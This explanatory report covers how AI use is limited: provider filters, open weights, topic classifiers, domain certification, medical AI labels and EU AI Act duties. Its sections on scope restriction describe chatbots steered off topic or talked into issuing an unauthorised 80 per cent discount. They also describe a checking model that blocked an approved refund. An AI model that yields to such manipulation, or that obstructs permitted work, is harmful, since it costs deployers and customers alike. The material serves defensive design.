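Filters work best when the content itself breaks the rule, almost regardless of the user's purpose. The clearest case is a known image of child sexual abuse, which a provider can recognise by comparing its digital fingerprint, or hash, with those on a list. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list.

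The text of a CV summary doesn't show whether its use will break the rule. The same summary could help a recruiter prepare for an interview, help an applicant improve a CV or serve as the only basis for a rejection, and only the last of these breaks the rule in the manager's case. A filter strict enough to stop the manager would also stop the recruiter and the applicant. The provider might notice an account that submits 300 CVs in an afternoon and asks for a score for each. It would have much less reason to notice a request for one summary, although the consequences for that applicant could be just as serious.

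A provider can use contracts to get some information that filters cannot supply. Anthropic's *K12 terms* require schools to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. This helps only if Anthropic has a reason to ask and the school has kept records. An employer is better placed to catch the manager's mistake because it can see both the summary and the shortlisting form. It could require the manager to open the CV before completing the form, and keep a record of the check.

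### Controls on downloaded weights

A provider loses most of these controls when it lets people download a model's weights.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account, age and regional checks | Provider can repeat them at any time | Provider can check only the person who downloads them, who may then pass on copies |
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them on every request | They run only if the operator installs them |
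| Trained refusal | Provider can correct it in an update | It comes with the weights, but the operator can change it or ignore updates |
| Review across requests | Provider can compare accounts over time | Provider receives no requests to compare |
| Suspension | Provider can close the account | Provider cannot switch off a copy |

Enforcing a use policy depends on who runs the model and who can see the requests, not only on whether the weights are public. Anthropic kept the weights of its Claude Gov models private but could not see the Department of War's prompts. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can filter requests much as Anthropic does for Claude.

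A hospital that does not want to send patient records to an outside company can run a model on its own computers. It then has to install its own filters, decide who may use the model and keep the logs. An organisation with a competent technical team can do this, and it may understand its staff's purposes better than an outside provider would. But a person who runs a model at home in order to misuse it has no reason to set up these controls.

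Strict checks on a hosted model can also lead people to use downloaded ones instead. The checks may still prevent harm if the downloadable model is much weaker, but they mostly cause delay if it is equally useful for the forbidden task. A provider that publishes weights has to test for dangerous abilities before release, because it cannot withdraw the model if it discovers them afterwards.

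## Keeping an AI assistant to its assigned subject

A provider's filters block only what the provider forbids for everyone. A bank, school or clinic that builds an assistant on a general model usually wants to keep it to a much narrower range of subjects, because the model can also write poems, plan holidays and give legal advice.

The restaurant chain Chipotle had an ordering assistant that would also write computer code. In 2026 two developers turned it into a free programming tool, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* The Information reported that the software company Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone persuaded Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Most off-topic answers harm nobody, but the deployer pays for them and takes the blame for the embarrassing ones. Off-topic answers also fall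 outside the validated envelope if the deployer has tested the assistant only on its assigned subject.

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer questions about accounts, cards and payments. Why the bank charged a fee for a card payment in Spain is an ordinary question, while a request for a Python program is clearly out of scope. A customer's question about whether he will owe tax on his savings interest is borderline, because the bank knows how much interest it paid him but not what else he earns. The assistant could answer in full, refuse, or tell him how much interest the bank paid and refer him to the tax authority for the rest.

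### Allowed subjects and forbidden content

A list of forbidden content, like a provider's use policy, permits anything it doesn't mention. The Python request breaks no rule about harmful content, so to block requests like it, the list would have to name programming, poetry, recipes, homework and every other unrelated subject. A list of allowed subjects excludes all of these without naming them.

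In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the ride-hailing company Uber. They gave a language model different descriptions of four assistants, one of them for banking, and had it allow or block messages to and from each assistant. The figures are percentages.

| What the checking model received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
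|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3 | 92.6 | 3.7 |
| Forbidden list | 14.5 | 87.2 | 8.7 |
| Allowed list | 83.3 | 96.8 | 3.7 |
| Allowed list, revised after studying errors | 93.5 | 97.0 | 3.6 |
| Revised allowed list and forbidden list | 96.8 | 99.2 | 8.2 |

The forbidden list caught most attacks but missed six out of seven harmless requests that were outside the assistant's job. Using both lists together caught slightly more of both kinds of request than the allowed list alone, but more than doubled the false blocks.

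The researchers labelled the test messages using the same allowed list that the checking model enforced, so the results measure how well a model applies a list, not whether the list covers everything customers may reasonably ask. If a bank forgot to include lost cards, this kind of test would count wrongly blocked questions about them as successes. Uber looks for such gaps by first running a new list on real traffic without letting it block anything.

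### Written instructions to the model

The cheapest method is a system prompt, text that the deployer places before every conversation. It can describe the permitted subjects and ask the assistant to answer part of the tax question, whereas a filter that only allows or blocks messages can't produce a partial answer. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want customers to mistake a remark about the weather for advice on delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to infer similar reasons and follow such instructions.

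However, the model may not follow its instructions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper. They asked each assistant 50 valid questions and 3,351 general-knowledge questions from other fields, then asked the general-knowledge questions again, disguised as questions about the assistant's own subject. The table gives percentages for some of the models on the English questions.

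| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question, telling the model to focus on its system prompt. Llama then refused 85 per cent of the disguised questions and still accepted 98 per cent of the valid ones. But with the same reminder, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43 per cent of valid questions, up from 3 per cent. A deployer therefore has to test any such reminder on the model it uses, and again whenever the provider replaces that model.

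A single failure can also affect the rest of a conversation. As a human-resources assistant, Llama initially refused 99.6 per cent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53 per cent after it had answered one disguised question.

### A separate topic classifier

A topic classifier compares the customer's message with a description of the assistant's job before the main model answers. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built one for use before a deployer has any real customer messages. They used GPT-4o to generate system prompts, with on-topic and off-topic questions for each, and trained small models on these. On 17,201 generated examples, the best classifier caught 99 per cent of off-topic questions, and 99 per cent of its rejections were correct. GPT-4o, given only instructions, caught 97 per cent, and 94 per cent of its rejections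 were correct.

Their data contained about as many off-topic questions as on-topic ones, a mix that is unlikely at a bank. Given that even split, those results imply that the classifier wrongly blocks about 1 per cent of on-topic questions. If only 200 of a bank's 10,000 questions were off topic, the classifier would correctly block 198 and wrongly block 98, so about a third of its rejections would be mistakes. Real customers may also write less clearly than GPT-4o does.

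Pal and colleagues report that Uber's classifier has a false-block rate below 1 per cent and a miss rate below 2 per cent in production. It also rejects 2.1 per cent of production prompts for being too long, and the false-block rate may not include these rejections.

An answer on the right subject can still be wrong. *Carolina Guide* (2026) reports that, in a test of 30 questions, a university's policy assistant correctly refused 12 of 14 unsuitable ones and answered 14 of 15 ordinary ones. One of the two unsuitable questions it failed to refuse was about the Aiken campus, and it answered with material from the Columbia campus. Air Canada's chatbot was also on topic when it told a customer about a policy that did not exist (University of Sydney, 2026). A deployer can guarantee that a classifier checks every message, but not that the classifier's decisions are right.

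### Training the model to decline other subjects

A developer can instead train the model itself to refuse, using examples of permitted and unwanted tasks. At IBM, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this:

- Fine-tuning trains the model to produce correct answers to permitted requests and a fixed refusal to others.
- Preference training gives the model a better and a worse reply to each request.
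- Circuit breakers change the model's internal representation of unwanted requests so that it cannot answer them normally.
- A probe leaves the model unchanged and uses a small classifier to read its internal numbers.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B, a small model, when the permitted tasks were either mathematics and programming or a group of language tasks such as summarising. The unwanted requests were of kinds absent from the training examples.

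| Method | Maths: unwanted requests refused | Maths: valid requests refused | Language: unwanted requests refused | Language: valid requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 28% | 16% | 42% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 0% | 28% | 1% |
| Preference training | 78% | 1% | 54% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 96% | 16% | 79% | 10% |
| Probe | 93% | 4% | 91% | 19% |

All four trained methods refused at least 95 per cent of unwanted requests of the kinds included in their training. They missed far more requests of the kinds the developers had left out, which is a serious weakness because nobody can list every subject a customer might raise. Fine-tuning worked better when the examples of unwanted requests were more varied. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning and probes for developers who can collect such examples.

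Training a model to stay on topic does not necessarily make it less capable. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), a model trained partly on dialogues for this purpose scored 7.42 on a general benchmark, compared with 7.26 for the same model trained without them. But training does not guarantee that a model will stay on topic when it receives a new request.

### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method limits the probability that an assistant will give a particular off-topic answer, however cleverly the user words the request. It uses these symbols:

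- x is the user's message, y is a possible answer, and N_y is the number of tokens in that answer.
- L is the general language model, and L(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to message x.
- G is a small guide model, and G(y) is the probability that it produces y without seeing x.
- k sets how far the two models may disagree per token, and T is the maximum number of attempts.
- M is the complete system, and M(y|x) is the probability that it returns y in reply to x.

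The method has four steps:

1. The developer trains G only on text from the permitted subject, so G gives very low probabilities to text about anything else.
2. L writes an answer y to the message x.
3. The system accepts the answer if log₂(L(y|x) ÷ G(y)) ≤ k × N_y. Otherwise, it rejects the answer because G finds it too unlikely compared with L.
4. After a rejection, L tries again. If the system has rejected T answers, it declines the request.

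The result is a bound that holds for every possible message x:

**M(y|x) ≤ 2^(k × N_y) × T × G(y)**

The bound holds because the system accepts y only if L(y|x), the probability that L produces y on one attempt, is at most 2^(k × N_y) × G(y). One attempt therefore cannot return y with a probability above that limit, and T attempts cannot return it with a probability above T times that limit. The user's wording cannot change G(y), because G does not take the user's message as input. If a manipulative prompt makes L much more likely to give an off-topic answer, the gap between the two models' probabilities for that answer widens and the system rejects it.

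The example below uses 10-token answers, with k = 2 and T = 1. The per-token probabilities come from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token under L | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability per token under G | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the whole answer under L | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Probability of the whole answer under G | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ |
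| log₂ of L's probability divided by G's | 10 | 33.2 |
| Limit (k × N_y) | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Bound for any message | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A different message could get the off-topic answer accepted, but only if L had at most about a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of producing that answer.

The bound applies to one exact answer, but there may be a huge number of ways to word an off-topic reply. If a trillion wordings each had a bound of 10⁻¹⁴, the bound on the probability of getting any of them would be about 1 per cent. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers is impractical, so they certify the system against a test set, using the highest bound for any off-topic answer in it.

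Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with Llama 3 (8B) as L and a guide model about a fortieth of its size. With a certified limit of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected 15 per cent of valid answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7 per cent. A service that handles ten requests a second receives more than 800,000 a day, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ would still allow a particular forbidden answer several times a day in the worst case. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service of that size that can tolerate one such answer a year.

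The guarantee also depends on the probability G assigns to a reply, which is not quite the same as whether the reply is on subject. "Once a year" is a sensible reply from a tax assistant to a question about how often to file a return. The system might accept the same reply to a question about how often to shower, because G's input does not include the question. G may also assign similar probabilities to a correct statement and its opposite, so the certificate does not show that an on-topic answer is true.

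### Limiting tools, data and actions

The bank can make a firmer promise about what the assistant does than about what it says. An assistant with no access to the payment system cannot move money, whatever a customer persuades it to write. If the bank's software retrieves only the records of the customer who has logged in, the model cannot reveal anyone else's balance. These limits work as long as ordinary software enforces them outside the model, but they do not stop the assistant from writing Python.

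Limits on what an assistant can do matter even when the conversation stays on topic. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to raise a discount to 80 per cent, and it then generated a code for that amount. A topic classifier would probably have allowed the conversation, since discounts are a normal subject for a shop. Checkout software that rejected any discount above 10 per cent would have stopped the code from working.

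Deployers can also have a second model check each action against written rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes rules such as giving no discounts and authorising returns only for orders from the last 60 days. Ordinary code can compare two dates more reliably than a language model, so a model is better kept for rules that need judgement.

A checking model can also be too strict. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a shop's back office had already approved a refund, and the approval was in the customer's profile. The checking model still blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim. The assistant passed the case to a human, and the customer did not get the refund during the test.

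Clearer permissions make unauthorised actions easier to catch. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that every checking model tested missed fewer of 143 unauthorised actions when it had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. These statements were complete because the researchers derived them from the correct answers, but a deployer's own rules may have gaps. The style of the wording may matter less. *ScopeBench* (2026) found no significant difference in how often models broke limits given in a short casual message and the same limits given in a formal brief.

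### When refusing is unsafe

Uber's classifier blocked 92.2 per cent of test messages that combined a valid request with an unwanted one. Blocking such a message is reasonable when the unwanted part asks for a poem. But if a customer writes to the bank's assistant, "I can't pay my card bill and I've just taken all my tablets", blocking the message could leave someone in danger with only a standard reply about the assistant's limits.

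Anthropic trains Claude to respond to people with suicidal thoughts with compassion and to point them to helplines or other human support. A deployer may restrict the subjects Claude discusses, but should not stop it from referring someone to the emergency services when a life is at risk. But this training has no effect if a topic classifier blocks the message before Claude receives it, so the deployer needs to check for emergencies before checking the subject.

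The customer-service system in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) has a separate model that checks for signs of vulnerability and can direct the customer to a specialist team by phone. Its developers measure accuracy with set trigger phrases, but real customers may describe their distress less directly. The system also blocks messages that are not in English. If that filter runs before the vulnerability model, it could block a message from a frightened customer who has switched to her first language.

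Many false alarms are acceptable in a check for emergencies if the response is mild. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm, especially if the assistant then carries on with the banking question. Ending the chat is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

Limits on actions need similar exceptions. A bank may sensibly stop its assistant from making payments, but a customer who reports that a thief is using her card needs it frozen at once. The bank could let the assistant freeze cards but not unfreeze them, since a mistaken freeze is usually easier to fix than a theft.

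## Intended-use labels and eligibility checks in medical AI

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States usually has to agree the software's limits with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The label lists these limits as the indications for use, which cover what the software detects, in which patients, who may use it and often with what equipment. The company has to support them with test results, so they are closer to a validated envelope than the limits companies choose for themselves, such as a carmaker's list of permitted roads or a bank's use policy for its chatbot.

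IDx-DR and EyeArt examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Both are for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. According to the FDA, IDx-DR is indicated for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400, while EyeArt is indicated for use with that camera and two Canon models. A clinic using one of those Canons can therefore use EyeArt within its indications but not IDx-DR, even if the Canon's pictures look the same to staff as the Topcon's.

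### Off-label use and off-label marketing

Doctors in the United States can generally use a device off label, meaning outside its indications. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act leaves practitioners free to use any legally marketed device on their own patients for any condition. But the device's maker normally needs the FDA's authorisation before promoting it for a new purpose, because marketing counts towards the intended use.

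Suppose a family doctor uses IDx-DR to test a 17-year-old because the nearest eye clinic is three hours away. That is off-label use, and the doctor is responsible for the decision. If the maker's sales staff recommended the same test to a children's hospital, they would be marketing an unauthorised use, since the main trial included nobody under 22.

Under the FDA's rule on intended use, a maker's knowledge that doctors use its device off-label to test teenagers does not by itself prove that the maker intends that use. FDA guidance from January 2025 describes how companies may send clinicians sound scientific information about unapproved uses. A maker can therefore know about widespread off-label use without having to test the device for that use or stop it.

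### How IDx-DR checks a patient

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first diagnostic AI that could give a result without a clinician also reading the images. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. A primary care clinic uses it to decide which patients to send to an eye specialist:

1. Staff confirm that the patient is an adult with diabetes, has no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and has no symptoms such as blurred vision.
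2. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision.
3. The software checks whether the photographs show the right area and whether their focus, colour and exposure are good enough.
4. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can make three more.
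5. If the photographs pass, the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If they never pass, it gives no result.

The main trial followed this procedure. Its operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. They also had to photograph ten people successfully, according to the FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The FDA made a training programme a condition of selling this kind of device.

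The software enforces only the third step and the refusal to give a result in the fifth. Retinal photographs do not show whether a doctor diagnosed retinopathy last year or whether the patient has started seeing floaters, so the clinic has to ask, and a busy receptionist may forget to.

### The pivotal trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care sites. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and withheld the results from IDx until the trial ended. The system's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detected) was 87.2 per cent, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared) was 90.7 per cent. Both figures are adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients, and both exceeded the preset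 targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent.

Of 852 patients with a complete expert reading to compare against, 33 (3.9 per cent) got no usable result from the system. (The FDA's summary gives both 33 and 38.) Ten of the 33 had the disease. If a clinic sent all 33 home, it would miss those ten cases too, and the system would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83 per cent, which is below the target. If the clinic referred all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88 per cent, would get further care. The maker therefore warns clinics to retest or refer any patient without a result.

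A clinic can follow the label exactly and still get less reliable positive results than the trial did if a smaller share of its patients have the disease. In the trial, about 24 per cent of patients had the disease, and 65 of the 238 positive results (27 per cent) were wrong. If only 10 per cent of a clinic's patients had it, just over half of the positive results would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

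### A German hospital without retakes

Later studies give a wider range of results. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, cites Dutch research in which sensitivity was between 79 and 91 per cent and specificity between 85 and 94 per cent, depending on the grading standard. A clinic comparing two published figures therefore has to check whether both are based on the same standard.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested IDx-DR at a German diabetes hospital under conditions well outside the American indications. The European version sorts patients into four grades of severity instead of the American version's two.

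| | American trial | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22 to 84 | 8 to 92 |
| Earlier eye disease | No known retinopathy | Any |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Topcon NW400 or Zeiss Visucam 500 |
| Retakes after a failed quality check | Yes | No |
| Eye drops to widen pupils | If needed | No |
| Patients without a usable result | 3.9% | 36.6% |

Of the 875 German patients, 92 had no complete set of photographs, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228. Patients with cataracts or small pupils were especially likely to get no result. Among the 47 patients photographed with the Zeiss camera, 40 per cent had no complete set.

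In the American trial, 35.3 per cent of participants needed at least one retry. The German study did not allow retakes, in order to imitate a busy clinic. That decision alone could account for much of the difference between the two studies, so the patients and the second camera may not explain all of it. A clinic that skips retakes and eye drops to save time is using the system outside the conditions in which it was validated, even if every patient meets the written criteria.

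Operators can also lose skill without practice. One medical student's share of unusable examinations fell from 46.9 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8 per cent after a 196-day break. One person's results are weak evidence, but they suggest that clinics should retrain staff after long absences.

When IDx-DR did give a result, it matched the ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2 per cent of patients, overestimated the severity of the disease in 41.0 per cent and underestimated it in 4.8 per cent. Some of these disagreements would not matter in the American version, which treats no retinopathy and mild retinopathy alike. Hunfeld and colleagues still concluded that a physician should supervise the system. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies of AI for retinopathy measure accuracy and not patient outcomes,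 so it is less clear whether such systems save patients' sight.

### Chatbots without a medical label

Clinicians also use general chatbots, which have no indications for use. In a 2025 survey of 2,108 British family doctors by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, 28 per cent said they used AI at work. This figure includes users of other AI tools, such as programs that write up consultations.

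Studies of clinicians using language models have had partly encouraging results. Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. Korom and colleagues (2025), some of whom were from OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when an OpenAI model checked their work. The clinics had built that model into their records system, so the result may not apply to a doctor who opens a chatbot in a browser.

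A general chatbot also has no input check comparable to IDx-DR's image check. Omar and colleagues (2025) put one invented detail, such as a test that does not exist, into each of 300 short cases. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the prompt reduced the average from 66 to 44 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a doctor who mistypes a test result cannot assume that the chatbot will flag the error.

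The FDA regulates products according to their intended use, so a general chatbot does not ordinarily become a medical device just because a doctor asks it about a rash. Congress has also exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, must advise health professionals rather than patients, and must let the professional independently check the reasons for its advice. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

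Under this exemption, makers initially judge whether their own software qualifies, and clinicians are left to check its advice. The exemption depends on clinicians having the time and knowledge to do so. IDx-DR cannot qualify because it analyses images.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah began testing a different combination of limits on 5 October 2026. Its pilot with the company Nolla Health lets software issue first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. The patient verifies their identity, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and the pilot does not cover oral drugs or severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

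Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample, which ASCO AI in Oncology describes as weekly. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, reports that they review 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a physician.

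| Limit | What enforces it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments on the approved list | Software | A treatment on the list can still be wrong for the patient |
| Accurate medical history | The patient's honesty | The patient may leave out an allergy or a pregnancy |
| Suitable prescriptions | Physicians, with less checking at each stage | Later reviews may come after the patient has started treatment |
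| Progress to the next stage | The state's written approval | Early stages include few patients |
| No services beyond the proposal | A contract with the state | The state has to find out about a breach |

To advance, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Observing no serious events in 100 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. With 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Agreement can also be inflated if physicians see the software's choice before making their own. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling cannot begin before 28 December 2026.

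Sampling measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong. A random 10 per cent sample would have only about a 41 per cent chance of including any of the five. The separate review of side effects may find errors that the sample misses, but only after the patient has been harmed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The exemption for decision support does not seem to cover it, because it analyses images of the face and interacts directly with patients.

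### Professional discretion and hard limits

Utah state bodies had already disagreed about how involved a physician must be. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for human review.

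In early data from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, though an independent evaluation was only beginning. The state also removed one drug from the approved list. That change takes effect for every patient at once and, unlike a warning, does not depend on each physician remembering it.

The argument for professional discretion is that trials exclude many people whom a device could help. A 21-year-old's retina does not differ meaningfully from a 22-year-old's. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so a patient refused an off-label test may not be tested at all. A strict age lock might also tempt staff to enter a false date of birth, which would allow the test but leave an error in the patient's record.

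Discretion to use a product off label is less useful when the clinician cannot judge the result. A doctor who prescribes a drug off label can often see whether the patient improves, but a primary care doctor may not be able to assess a retina, and a patient with early retinopathy may notice nothing wrong. The maker of IDx-DR also assumes contractual liability for its results, which gives it its own reason to want firm limits on use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

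Hard limits make the most sense for things the software can verify and the clinician cannot easily correct, such as the camera model, the image quality and the list of permitted drugs. For a patient's age or medical history, the software could let a clinician override the limit and record a reason. The maker could then use these records to decide which patients to include in its next trial.

A refusal also protects the patient only if someone else can examine them. The German hospital had an ophthalmologist available once a week. At the rate Hunfeld and colleagues measured, that specialist would have to examine 37 of every 100 patients because the software gave no result.

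## What regulators require of makers, deployers and users

The FDA reviews the limits of a diagnostic program before a company may sell it, but doctors can still use it outside those limits. The EU's AI Act puts duties on organisations that use AI as well as on those that make it. A deployer that uses a system for a sensitive new purpose can take on the maker's duties.

### The division of duties in the AI Act

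Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. Some are AI components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others serve one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, credit and policing. The work falls roughly in this order:

1. The provider states the intended purpose. Under Article 9, it then assesses the risks of that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
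2. The provider reduces those risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It deals with what is left through safeguards, and through information and training for deployers.
3. The provider builds in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system. It also writes instructions, which have to cover foreseeable misuse that could create risks.
4. The deployer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it makes sure that they suit the intended purpose.
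5. The deployer monitors the system and keeps any logs under its control for at least six months. It reports a serious incident to the provider first, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
6. The deployer tells people when a system in an Annex III category makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and alert the authorities and the provider or distributor.

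Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from these duties (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A job applicant who polishes her CV with a chatbot is therefore not subject to Article 26, but a manager who uses AI to score that CV at work is not exempt.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for one job, asks a general chatbot to score each CV, and interviews the ten highest scorers. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and scoring applicants on how well they would do a job almost certainly counts as profiling.

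The chatbot's maker did not supply it for this purpose. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), a deployer becomes the provider of a system, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The company would then need, among other things, a risk-management process, technical documentation and an assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

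The maker would still have to help. Since the July 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one.

| Situation | Who is the provider of the ranking system | Help from the chatbot's maker |
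|---|---|---|
| Company buys software sold for ranking applicants | The software's maker | Depends on its contract with the software's maker, if the software uses the chatbot's model |
| Company uses a general chatbot, and its maker has ruled out high-risk uses | Probably the company | None required |
| Company uses a general chatbot, and its maker has not ruled them out | Probably the company | Documents, known failures and access for testing |

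In the second case, the company has to vouch for a model that it cannot inspect. In practice, it would have to stop using the model this way or buy software meant for recruitment. That is a reasonable result if the company reads the policy, but otherwise applicants gain little, because the maker has met its obligation by publishing a sentence.

It is less clear which policies count as ruling out high-risk uses. Microsoft's ban on filtering job applications with Copilot probably counts for recruitment. In November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic required human involvement in decisions about jobs, which suggests that they accepted such uses with conditions. A company that uses their systems for hiring could therefore argue that OpenAI and Anthropic owe it help, or even that hiring was part of the systems' intended purpose.

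The exemption is also badly drafted. Where it applies, it cancels the whole paragraph, including the rule that the first maker stops being the provider. Read literally, it would leave a maker that forbids high-risk uses responsible for them. Legislators probably meant to remove only the duties on cooperation and documents, since the rest of the sentence mentions nothing else.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about the system. It is uncertain whether a single manager who tries the chatbot without permission changes that purpose, or whether the company has to adopt the practice. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on high-risk classification and on responsibilities between companies, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

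### Application dates after the 2026 amendments

The company in the example has about a year before any of these high-risk duties apply. According to National Law Review, the EU's amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
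| General application date | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. They also describe a grace period under which a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

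The maker of a recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the provider's duties for as long as it does not change the program's design. This gives makers a reason to postpone improvements. It will probably matter less for chatbots, because their makers often replace the underlying models.

Other laws already apply. EU data protection law restricts when a company can rely solely on automated processing to make decisions that seriously affect a person, and discrimination law covers hiring whatever tool the employer uses.

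### Driver misuse and defects in the United States

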